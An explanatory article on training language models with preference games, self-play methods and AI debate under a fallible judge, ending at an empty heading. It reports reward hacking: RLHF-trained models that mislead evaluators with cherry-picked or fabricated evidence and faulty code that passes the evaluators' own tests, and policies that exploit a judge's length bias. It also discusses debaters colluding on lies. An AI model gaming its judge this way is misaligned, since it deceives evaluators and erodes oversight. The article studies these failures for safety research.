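# Preference games and debate as ways to train AI models under a fallible judge

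## Training a model against a judge who can be wrong

Preference games and debate are two families of methods that train a language model by having copies of it compete before a judge. In a preference game, each copy answers the same prompt and earns reward when the judge prefers its answer. In debate, the copies also argue over the answers, and a copy earns reward when its attack or defence persuades the judge. Researchers proposed both as alternatives to standard training on human or machine judgements, which depends on those judgements being coherent and correct.

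Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y and draws its answer from that distribution, which is called the model's policy. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer earns a reward, and training shifts probability towards the answers that earned more. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that Atari games have a score and board games have a winner, but answering emails or running a business comes with no reward function, and the objective exists only in what the user intends. For tasks like these, a judge, who can be a human or a model, has to evaluate the output and decide the reward.

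### From comparisons to a reward

A judge can score a single answer, which gives a scalar reward directly, or pick the better of two answers. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) note in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find comparisons easier to give than absolute scores. A rater who can't decide whether a summary deserves a 6 or a 7 can often still tell which of two summaries is better. But standard reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to get one from comparisons.

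*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as a loop with two phases. Developers first show people pairs of outputs, record which one each person prefers, and use these preferences to fit a reward model, typically a second neural network, that scores outputs. They then train the policy to produce outputs with high scores. With language models, they usually subtract a penalty from the score when the policy strays too far from where it started. The loop can then repeat with outputs from the new policy.

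The link between scores and comparisons is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big)}$$

The left side is the preference function, the probability that the judge prefers answer y to answer y' for prompt x, and r is the score. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) compares the result to chess Elo ratings, which use a single number per player to estimate that player's chances against everyone else.

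The formula allows for mistakes by the judge, and random mistakes average out over enough comparisons. Systematic mistakes remain, so a judge who consistently overrates confident answers will produce a reward model that overrates them too.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, uses a language model as the judge instead of a person. The model's verdicts can replace the human comparisons used to fit a reward model, or they can serve directly as the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used verdicts directly as the reward for mathematics problems. A judge model read the question and a proposed solution, then voted eight times independently on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of favourable votes, so six out of eight earned 0.75. The judge model did not change during training. One AI judge can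 cover many tasks for which nobody has an answer key, and Kenton and colleagues think RLAIF could become a dominant way of training models on such tasks. They also think it natural for developers to have the previous generation's model judge the next one, in which case the judge will probably be weaker than the model it judges.

### Two players and one judge

A preference game uses the judge's comparisons between answers without giving each answer a score. Suppose two players each answer the same prompt with either A or B, and the judge prefers A to B 70% of the time. Each player's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers their answer, or 0.5 if both give the same answer. The first number in each cell below is player 1's payoff.

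| | Player 2 submits A | Player 2 submits B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 submits A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| Player 1 submits B | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum game, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. Subtracting 0.5 from every payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing the players' best choices. If both players submit B, either can switch to A and go from 0.5 to 0.7, so they won't both stay with B. If both submit A, a player who switches to B falls to 0.3. Both submitting A is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

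Real prompts have too many possible answers to list in a table, and the strategies are whole policies. Developers approximate the equilibrium by self-play, training a model against copies of itself so that the opponent improves as fast as the learner. Self-play produced very strong programs for Go and chess. It suits preference games because both players face the same choices and payoffs. Swamy and colleagues proved that a single policy can approximate the equilibrium by playing against itself, without a separately trained opponent.

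### Inconsistent judges and mistaken judges

One reason to use a game is that the judge's preferences may not fit on any single scale. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. The group's preferences are intransitive, meaning that they run in a cycle. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet formalised in the eighteenth century. No reward function can reproduce it, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these three raters gives all the answers the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair, when the true split is two to one.

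A set of n answers has n(n−1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains, the formula's scores provide only n−1 free numbers to match them. For 50 answers, that is 49 numbers for 1,225 probabilities.

Preferences can cause problems even when they don't form a cycle. Swamy and colleagues imagine two answers, each preferred by half the population. If sampling error gives one a slightly higher score, a policy that maximises the score will produce that answer nearly every time, leaving the people who prefer the other dissatisfied.

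AI judges are also inconsistent, and there is decent evidence that the inconsistency isn't just noise. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models choose between pairs from sets of 50 items, in both orders and under four wordings. Some choices were matters of taste or morals, and others had right answers, such as which of two US cities has more people. For nearly every combination of model and task, they could reject the hypothesis that the choices came from one ranking plus random noise. When choosing whom a runaway car should sacrifice, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

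I wouldn't be right to read this as every AI judge going in circles.

The test also detects failures milder than an outright cycle, and for one of the seven models, Gemma 4 31B, a single ranking was enough to describe the choices on three of the four tasks. Still, *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that intransitivity is common and gets worse in weaker judges, which is a problem if the judge is an older, weaker model than the one being trained.

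A judge can also be consistent and wrong. For example, a rater who always prefers the better-written of two proofs produces a consistent ranking that Bradley-Terry scores fit well, but the ranking is wrong whenever the better-written proof contains the error. More comparisons don't help, and neither do more raters if they all miss the same errors.

Training makes the problem of a fallible judge worse, because the policy drifts towards answers the judge overrates. Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. In a standard example, a boat in a video game learned to circle and hit the same target over and over because each hit earned points. The boat exploited a flaw in the scoring rule, while a policy trained with a human judge exploits flaws in what the person notices.

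In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied human judges, distinguishing whether an answer is correct from whether a human evaluator approves of it, and both from the automatic reward that stands in for approval during training. They put two 7-billion-parameter models through ordinary RLHF, one on questions about long passages and one on programming problems, and gave evaluators three minutes per question or ten minutes per program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three setups, while correctness barely changed. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. Although nobody had set out to train the models to mislead, they cherry-picked or fabricated supporting evidence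 after training and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own simple tests.

These were small models and hurried evaluators, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to current systems, but the pattern seems to. When Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy against the weaker Flash Lite judge alone, its reward on held-out problems kept rising while its accuracy fell from an early peak of about 73%. Having people check the AI judge seems to be only a partial remedy. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of AI judges for teaching videos, human experts caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted in the judge's output.

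### Work that the judge cannot check

More time and better-paid evaluators would fix some of these errors, but a judge may miss other flaws however long she looks. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by how much a human can do. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. They can't demonstrate a backflip in the body of an oddly built simulated robot, but they can recognise a good one, which is all RLHF requires. In the hardest tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for a human to detect. Later that year, Leike and colleagues made the limit explicit by assuming that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They set aside the question of whose preferences should count.

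Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising models whose work the supervisor cannot check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) considers systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. It uses an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, but also much outdated and debunked material. The question is whether people with no medical training could get the model to give only sound advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Methods for doing this are still mostly at the research stage, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

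Researchers developed preference games mainly to handle inconsistent preferences. Munos and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues both start from preferences that no single score can represent. So do Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), whose method in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* trains a language model to play such a game. Munos and colleagues mention that optimising preferences directly might avoid reward hacking. Doing so removes the error that comes from reducing preferences to a score, but the judge's own errors remain in the preference function. Irving and colleagues proposed debate to address the judge's mistakes. They worried that a human would overlook a flaw, so they proposed rewarding a second player for pointing it out.

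In the game with answers A and B, if the judge picks A over B 70% of the time, the equilibrium is for both players to submit A, even when only B is correct. But a judge who sees two answers side by side may notice a discrepancy that neither would have revealed alone, such as different totals at the end of the same calculation, so competition between answers could itself help the judge catch some errors. It is an open question whether this is enough, or whether the players must also be able to earn reward by exposing each other's errors.

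## How a preference game works

Because the strategies in a preference game are whole policies, the payoff has to compare one policy with another. Munos and colleagues use the probability that the judge prefers an answer drawn from policy π to an answer drawn from a rival policy π′:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x),\; y' \sim \pi'(\cdot|x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

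E is the average over prompts and over the answers that each policy gives. If the judge prefers A to B 70% of the time, a policy that gives A nine times out of ten and B otherwise scores 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68 against a rival that always gives B. The rival scores 0.32.

### The policy that no rival beats

Munos and colleagues call their approach Nash learning from human feedback. They look for the policy

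$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

A candidate policy π is scored by its win rate against the rival that beats it most often. The best candidate has the highest such score. The score can't exceed one half, because π wins half the time against a copy of itself. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy reaches one half, and two players who both use it are at a Nash equilibrium.

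Such a policy is a von Neumann winner, a term from a 2015 paper by Dudík and colleagues. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with a Condorcet winner, a single answer that the judge prefers to every other answer more than half the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner always submits it. If the judge's preferences run in a cycle, there may be no Condorcet winner, but a policy that picks among the answers at random, in the right proportions, still ensures that the judge prefers no rival policy more than half the time. These results depend only on the judge's preferences, so they hold even if the judge prefers a false answer.

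The judge in this game is usually a preference model, a network that takes the prompt and both answers and estimates which answer people would choose. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model instructed to compare two answers, then training it further on human comparisons. They expect such a model to depend less than a reward model on which answers were in its training data. A reward model's score for an answer reflects how that answer did against the others in the data, so comparisons with different answers would have produced a different score. A preference model is given both answers and only has to estimate which one would win. This advantage strictly holds only with unlimited data and a perfect fit, and Munos and colleagues accept that real preference models will still be worse on kinds of answer that were rare in their training data.

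### A price for leaving the reference model

That weakness is one reason for a second version of the game, in which each player pays for moving away from a reference model μ, typically the model as it was before this stage of training:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as π concentrates on answers that μ rarely gives. The number τ sets how heavily each player is penalized for this divergence. Each player's penalty is added to the other's payoff, so the game is still constant-sum.

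Suppose the reference model in the two-answer game gives A and B equally often. Without a penalty, both players always submit A at equilibrium. With τ = 0.1, they submit A about 88% of the time, and with τ = 0.5, about 60%. The less a developer trusts the judge on unfamiliar answers, the larger the τ they would choose. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalty also makes the equilibrium unique. Without it there can be several, for example when two answers do equally well against every answer.

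### One round of self-play

Wu and colleagues look for the equilibrium of the game without the penalty. Their method, self-play preference optimization or SPPO, builds on an update rule that Freund and Schapire analysed for repeated games in 1999:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) = \frac{\pi_t(y|x)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big)}{Z_t(x)}$$

Here P(y ≻ π_t | x) is the win rate of answer y against answers from the current policy, η (eta) is the step size, and Z_t(x) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. The update shifts probability toward answers that often beat the current policy's answers and away from those that often lose.

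Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. The policy gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, and η = 1. C wins two thirds of its comparisons with A, one third of those with B and half of those with another C, so its win rate is 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.542. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Answer | Probability before | Win rate | Probability after |
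|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.458 | 0.240 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.542 | 0.261 |

C becomes more common because it usually beats A, the most common answer, and B becomes less common because it usually loses to A. The equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time, since every answer then wins exactly half of its comparisons.

The policy circles that point instead of moving straight to it. An opponent who always submitted C would win 54.2% of the time against the old policy and 54.3% against the new one, so this update has made the policy very slightly easier to beat. As C becomes more common, B starts to gain because B beats C, and later A gains because A beats B. With η = 1, the probabilities take roughly 70 rounds to complete a cycle, and A then peaks at about 55% instead of 50%. Over the whole cycle, A, B and C each average close to a third.

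The equilibrium is fairly stable when group sizes change. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people whose combined preferences form this kind of cycle when the groups are equally large. If one group shrinks to 30% of the population and the others grow to 35% each, the equilibrium probabilities move from a third each to 35%, 35% and 30%. But a tiny change in group sizes could make a policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry score switch entirely to a different answer.

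### Why the guarantee covers an average

The worked cycle explains an odd feature of the theorem that Wu and colleagues prove. It covers the average policy over all T rounds, written π̄_T, which means picking one of the rounds at random and answering with the model from that round:

$$\max_{\pi} P(\pi \succ \bar\pi_T) - \min_{\pi} P(\bar\pi_T \succ \pi) = O\big(1/\sqrt{T}\big)$$

The left side is the highest win rate that any rival can reach against the average policy, minus the average policy's lowest win rate against any rival. This gap is zero at the equilibrium and about 0.08 for the starting policy in the worked cycle. Because the error is of order 1/√T, halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

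The theorem does not closely match an actual training run. It assumes that the model can fit each update exactly, and it uses a step size that shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows. The proof also contains a constant that depends on the probability the starting model assigns to its least likely answer. Wu and colleagues concede that this constant is large, and for texts of ordinary length it makes the bound too loose to guarantee anything after three rounds, which is as long as they trained. They also tested the models from individual rounds, whereas the theorem applies to drawing at random from the models of all the rounds.

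Keeping every past model takes a lot of storage, so Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD, an algorithm whose latest policy approaches the equilibrium of the game with the penalty. In each round, the policy competes against a blend of itself and the reference model, which pulls it back when it starts to cycle. After T rounds, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). With τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 8,000 rounds. The proof also assumes that the algorithm can set the probability of each answer independently, which isn't true of a neural network.

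### From the update rule to a training run

Nobody can compute a win rate for every possible text, so Wu and colleagues estimate the update from samples:

1. Draw K = 5 answers from the current model for each prompt.
2. Ask the judge for the probability that each answer beats each of the others.
3. Average these probabilities to estimate each answer's win rate, counting a comparison with itself as one half.
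4. Keep the answers that the judge scores highest and lowest.
5. Train the model so that, for each answer kept, log(π_new(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) comes as close as possible to η × (win rate − 1/2), using the squared difference as the loss.
6. Repeat from the first step with the new model.

An answer that beats the other four with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 has an estimated win rate of 0.7. With η = 1, the target in step 5 would be 0.2, which makes the answer about 22% more likely. Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000 in their experiments, so the same win rate gives a target of 200, much larger than in the worked cycle.

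The 1/2 in step 5 replaces the term with Z_t(x), which would take many more samples to estimate. With this value, an answer that wins half the time keeps its probability. The substitution is accurate when the judge's preferences look like coin flips. If the judge ranked the answers in a strict order, then at η = 1,000 the correct constant would be close to η, about twice the one Wu and colleagues used. They argue that the constant mostly serves to reduce noise and needn't be exact.

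The SPPO loss in step 5 also differs from those of two common methods that train on pairs of winning and losing answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. Identity preference optimization (IPO) drops that assumption and works with the preference probabilities. Let a be the change in the winner's log-probability and b the change in the loser's, each divided by η. The DPO and IPO losses depend only on a − b. When the judge is certain who won, the IPO loss is (a − b − 1)², and the SPPO loss is (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)². If training gives a = −1 and b = −2, the IPO loss is zero even though the winner has become less likely. The SPPO loss is 4.5, and further training would push the winner's probability back up.

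### Other routes to the same equilibrium

Several groups published related methods at about the same time. The methods differ mainly in how they update the policy. Swamy and colleagues developed SPO, which uses the same rule in theory, but in practice treats the win rate against the policy's own samples as a reward and maximises it with standard reinforcement learning. They tested it on simulated robots and games.

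*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) replaces reinforcement learning with a series of regression problems on large batches of answers. Its method, DNO, trains the model to predict its win rates from its own log-probabilities. The practical version used GPT-4 as the judge, added GPT-4's answers to the training data and kept only pairs with a clear winner. Wu and colleagues consider that version essentially the same as repeated DPO. Its 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose from 7% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of everyday instructions. Part of that gain may have come from using GPT-4, a much stronger model, as the teacher.

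Iterative Nash Policy Optimization, or INPO (2024), also learns from pairs of winning and losing answers, and adds a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) object that DNO and INPO can widen the gap between two answers without making the better one more likely, which is the same weakness as in the example with a = −1 and b = −2.

More recently, Tiapkin and colleagues studied the stability of a simple form of self-play that is equivalent to running IPO repeatedly on fresh answers. They proved that its latest policy converges even when the policy has shared parameters, as a neural network does, provided that the parameters satisfy some regularity conditions and the KL penalty is strong enough. With a weaker penalty, the policy may become unstable because its opponent changes as fast as it does. To address this, their Nash Prox algorithm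 also keeps the policy close to a second reference model, whose parameters are a running average of the policy's own recent parameters. The version they analysed does not require a minimum strength for the original KL penalty.

You can also play the game without training anything. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, draw up to 64 answers to a prompt from an unchanged model, have the judge compare every pair (2,016 comparisons for 64 answers) and solve for the equilibrium mixture over those answers. On a summarisation task scored by a separate AI judge, this raised the model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.5%, about the same as a version of the model trained with DPO.

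Hosseini and colleagues also worked out how an imperfect preference model limits the result. Let ε be the preference model's root-mean-square error when it predicts the population's preferences between pairs of answers from the base model. The gap from the true equilibrium is then at most 3εC, where C measures how rarely the base model gives some of its answers. If the base model gives ten answers equally often, C is 10, so an error of 0.02 allows a gap of up to 0.6. They also proved that no method of this kind can guarantee a gap below about 0.07 in that case. Both bounds get worse as C grows, and C can be enormous for open-ended text. More computation can't remove this error, because it comes from the judge.

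### What SPPO achieved in 2024

The main SPPO experiment used models that were small even for its time. The policy was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the frozen judge was PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion. Wu and colleagues took about 60,000 prompts from a public dataset, UltraFeedback, and split them evenly across three rounds. They needed no example answers from people or stronger models.

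The main test of SPPO was AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the evaluator's preference for longer answers. SPPO raised this rate from 17.11% to 24.79% after one round, 26.89% after two and 28.53% after three. With a stronger starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate rose from 22.92% to 38.77%.

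Answers also got longer, from an average of 1,676 characters to 2,163. Some of the extra length may have been useful detail, but some may have come from PairRM's bias towards long answers. The table compares SPPO with DPO and IPO after three rounds with the same starting model and judge. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, so the accuracy column doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

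| Mistral-7B model | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.11% | 1,676 | 41.93% |
| DPO | 22.30% | 2,189 | 32.30% |
| IPO | 20.06% | 2,760 | 37.45% |
| SPPO | 28.53% | 2,163 | 42.68% |

DPO lowered the model's accuracy in mathematics by almost ten percentage points while improving its win rate. SPPO avoided this loss, but its final accuracy was less than one point above the starting model's and below the 44.35% it had reached after the second round. Wu and colleagues suggest that aligning a model to PairRM's preferences may not improve its general abilities and can harm them.

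The IPO result is the clearest sign of a model exploiting its judge. PairRM preferred the final IPO model's answers to SPPO's, but GPT-4-Turbo ranked SPPO higher, and SPPO also did better in mathematics. Wu and colleagues attribute this to IPO exploiting PairRM's bias towards length. IPO's answers had grown by about 1,100 characters, which fits that explanation, but the experiment didn't isolate length from the other changes.

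They credit SPPO's update rule with keeping the model closer to where it started. That may be right, but the game alone can't explain why SPPO and repeated IPO differ after three rounds in how much they exploit the judge, because both approximate the equilibrium of a preference game. The way SPPO estimates win rates also affects answer length. When Wu and colleagues used only the best and worst answers for the estimates, instead of all five, the final answers averaged 1,961 characters and the length-controlled win rate was almost the same, at 28.26%.

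### Training for longer against the same judge

Three rounds are too few to show whether SPPO would eventually run into the same trouble. Tang and colleagues repeated the Mistral experiment and continued for nine rounds. Their best length-controlled win rate, 29.17%, came in the third round, and performance then declined. They hypothesise that this was over-optimisation, in which the policy keeps improving by PairRM's standard after it has stopped improving by other measures. SPPO has no penalty for moving away from the original model. Each round starts from the previous round's model, so small changes can add up to a large one, and PairRM may be least reliable on the unfamiliar answers that result.

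Their method, RSPO, adds such a penalty to the SPPO loss. They tried several, including reverse KL divergence, which Munos and colleagues use, and forward KL, which averages over the reference model's answers and so penalises a policy for making those answers less likely. On Mistral, a combination of both reached 35.44% after three rounds, compared with 34.21% for reverse KL alone and 28.53% for SPPO. The improvement was smaller on other models, from 38.77% to 43.66% on Llama-3-8B and from 50.54% to 51.83% on Google's Gemma-2-2B.

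On Mistral, a stronger reverse KL penalty made answers longer, while a stronger forward KL penalty made them shorter. With both penalties combined, answers averaged 2,286 characters, slightly longer than SPPO's. Reverse KL also made the answers to a given prompt more varied, which is surprising because people usually associate it with less variety. Tang and colleagues suggest that the reference model already has several good ways to answer and that staying near it preserves them, whereas self-play without a penalty may settle on one of several equally good answers.

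This is good evidence that a penalty helps, at least for small models with a small judge. But Tang and colleagues had to tune its type and strength for each model, and their main measure is still the verdict of another AI judge. A penalty also discourages distance from the reference policy whether the change is a real improvement or an error that the judge has missed. A stronger penalty therefore limits both how far the policy can exploit the judge and how much it can learn.

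### What the opponent contributes

An opponent is useful partly because its answers improve. In a summarisation experiment, Munos and colleagues trained one policy only against the fixed starting model. It beat that model 94% of the time but beat a policy from ordinary RLHF only 15% of the time, as judged by PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. Nash-MD, with a small share of the starting model blended into the opponent, beat the RLHF policy 60% of the time and plain self-play 59%. Munos and colleagues used the same settings for all the preference-game methods instead of tuning each one, and didn't intend the experiment to show that one method is superior. The weak result for the fixed opponent still makes sense, because a policy that already wins nearly every comparison has little left to learn from them.

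The opponent supplies only a rival answer, however good it gets. In SPPO, the opponents are the other answers that the same model gave to the same prompt. The model produces each answer without seeing the one it will compete with, so it can't quote a doubtful step, ask for a source or explain why a calculation fails. The judge reads two answers and returns a probability. An answer loses reward for a hidden error only if the judge spots it. A model that recognises the error can avoid it in its own answer, but it gets no reward for pointing it out.

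## How debate works

Debate adds a reward for pointing out errors in the rival's answer. A round of the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 has five steps:

1. Both players receive the same question.
2. Each player gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The players take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, then picks a winner.
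5. The game is zero-sum, so each player tries to make their own victory as likely as possible.

Without step 3, debate would be a preference game. The statements give the judge more to consider, but they also give the players more ways to influence the judge, so the judge needs instructions about what counts as winning. Irving and colleagues suggest: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

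The players choose what to argue, unlike a lawyer, who has to defend her client, or contestants in a school debate, who have to defend whichever side they draw. If both players think the same answer is right, both can give it, and they then compete to explain it better or to catch each other's mistakes.

The judge earns no reward. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats the judge as part of the rules rather than as a third player. Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers can train a model on a sample of human verdicts and have it decide most debates, much as a reward model stands in for human raters in RLHF. Irving and colleagues expect this model can be less capable than the debaters, because they assume judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

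### Debating in training, answering in use

Debate is a training method. After training, the model can stop after step 2 and answer the question without an opponent or judge. The hope is that, because its opponents were rewarded for pointing out flaws in its answers, the model will have learned to give answers that withstand criticism.

Developers can also keep the debate running after training. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a version in which one copy of the model answers, another looks for flaws in the answer, and the user trusts it unless the second copy finds one. No human has to judge these debates.

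Researchers also use "debate" to describe a different technique, in which several models discuss a question in turn and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes this from debate in front of a judge. The discussion may improve the answer, but the models don't compete to persuade a judge.

Debate is a zero-sum game, so a player who goes along with the other's lie gives up a chance to win by exposing it. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both players when both are honest, which is appealing because training a model to win arguments sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They rejected the idea because developers have no independent test of honesty, so two players who could win together might agree on a consistent set of lies.

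### Why lying might be harder

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar must be able to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it.

Irving and colleagues built a website where people could try this. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see. The players can say anything, true or false, but each can reveal one pixel to the judge. Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and Bob claims it is a dog. Alice draws a thin rectangle and says the cat's green eye is at its centre. Bob can't admit there is an eye there, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits everything he has already said, and eventually the two disagree about the colour of a single pixel,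 which Alice reveals.

She may not even have to reveal the pixel. If she lied about its colour, Bob could win by revealing it, so if he doesn't, the judge can assume he accepts her claim. Nobody can fake a revealed pixel, so this one check supports a whole conversation of claims that the judge can't verify.

The honest player usually won these games, but the games were informal. The organisers also limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, since people struggle to make up detailed lies. A capable language model may be much better at this, so the games are weak evidence about models.

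If the central claim is true, Irving and colleagues hope that both players will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium. They also hope that self-play will get close to such an equilibrium and stay there, and that the resulting models will be about as capable as models trained without any safety measures.

None of these follows automatically. For example, both players might learn to be honest and then, with no lies left to catch, forget how to catch them. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while. The policy in a preference game can also cycle, but because the judge's preferences are cyclic rather than because the players have lost a skill. Training against opponents from earlier stages sometimes prevents such cycles, but it isn't guaranteed to.

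*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a debate protocol would have to achieve for a developer to rely on it. At equilibrium, a dishonest answer must never earn more than an honest one. This must also hold for debaters with realistic computing power, because otherwise training could never reach the equilibrium. The central claim may not hold for every subject. Soon after the original proposal, Leike and colleagues asked whether it would hold for statements that can't easily be fact-checked.

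### How one line of argument can be enough

The full case for an answer can be enormous. If a player has ten reasonable things to say at each turn, six turns allow a million possible exchanges. The judge reads only one of them, which is six statements long.

Debate can work because the players choose which exchange the judge reads. Each player attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so an answer that survives the best attack would probably have survived the others. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. The right opening move depends on a vast tree of possible games, but one game between two strong players is evidence about which moves were good, and an amateur can count the score at the end.

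For example, suppose Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the counts must add up to seven. Bob then challenges one half, and Alice must split that half in the same way.

| Alice's disputed claim | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 4 and 2 | 9 to 16 |
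| 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 1 from 9 to 12, 2 from 13 to 16 | 1 and 1 | 13 to 16 |
| 2 primes from 13 to 16 | 1 from 13 to 14, 1 from 15 to 16 | 1 and 0 | 15 to 16 |
| 1 prime from 15 to 16 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four challenges, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but a wrong total always leaves at least one half with a wrong count. If she had said six and given true counts throughout, Bob would have had no winning challenge, so her best strategy is to tell the truth from the start.

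The judge did four small additions and checked one number instead of counting the primes herself. The complete tree of claims, from the full range down to single numbers, has 31 counts, and she read nine of them. Doubling the range adds only one challenge. For the numbers up to 1,048,576, the tree has more than two million counts, and the judge would read 41 of them in a debate of 20 challenges.

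Bob has to do much more work, because he must know which half is wrong each time. If he chose halves at random, he would reach the number 15 only once in 16 debates, and in the larger range he would find a single false claim about once in a million. One line of argument is therefore good evidence about the whole tree only if the opponent is strong. If neither player can find the flaw in feasible time, the argument is called obfuscated, and some later protocols try to solve this problem.

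A similar method works for a long calculation. If it has 1,000 steps, Alice states the result after step 500 and after step 1,000, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after about ten challenges they are arguing over a single step. This requires each step to have only one correct outcome. If the calculation includes chance events, Alice could choose outcomes that are individually plausible but together lead to an extremely unlikely result.

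The judge also has to accept that refuting one claim is enough to win. In competitive debating, speakers lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered, but in the 2018 game, a player who makes several arguments loses if the opponent shows that one of them is wrong. Otherwise the players would have to go through the whole tree. Irving and colleagues worry that people may find this rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving argument and one weak one, and Alice refutes the weak one, the judge may still side with Bob.

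### Why players must commit in advance

The prime-counting debate works only because Alice gives both counts before Bob chooses a half. If Bob had to choose first, Alice could count his half correctly and add the extra prime to the other half. For example, if he chose 9 to 16, she could say that it contains two primes and that 1 to 8 contains five. Her total would still be seven, and she could answer every later challenge truthfully.

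Committing in advance (precommitment) stops a liar from changing the story to suit each attack. An honest player loses little by committing, since the true counts are the same whichever half Bob picks. Without precommitment, the honest player might have to refute many different lies in one debate, possibly too many for a short one.

### What a limited judge could decide in theory

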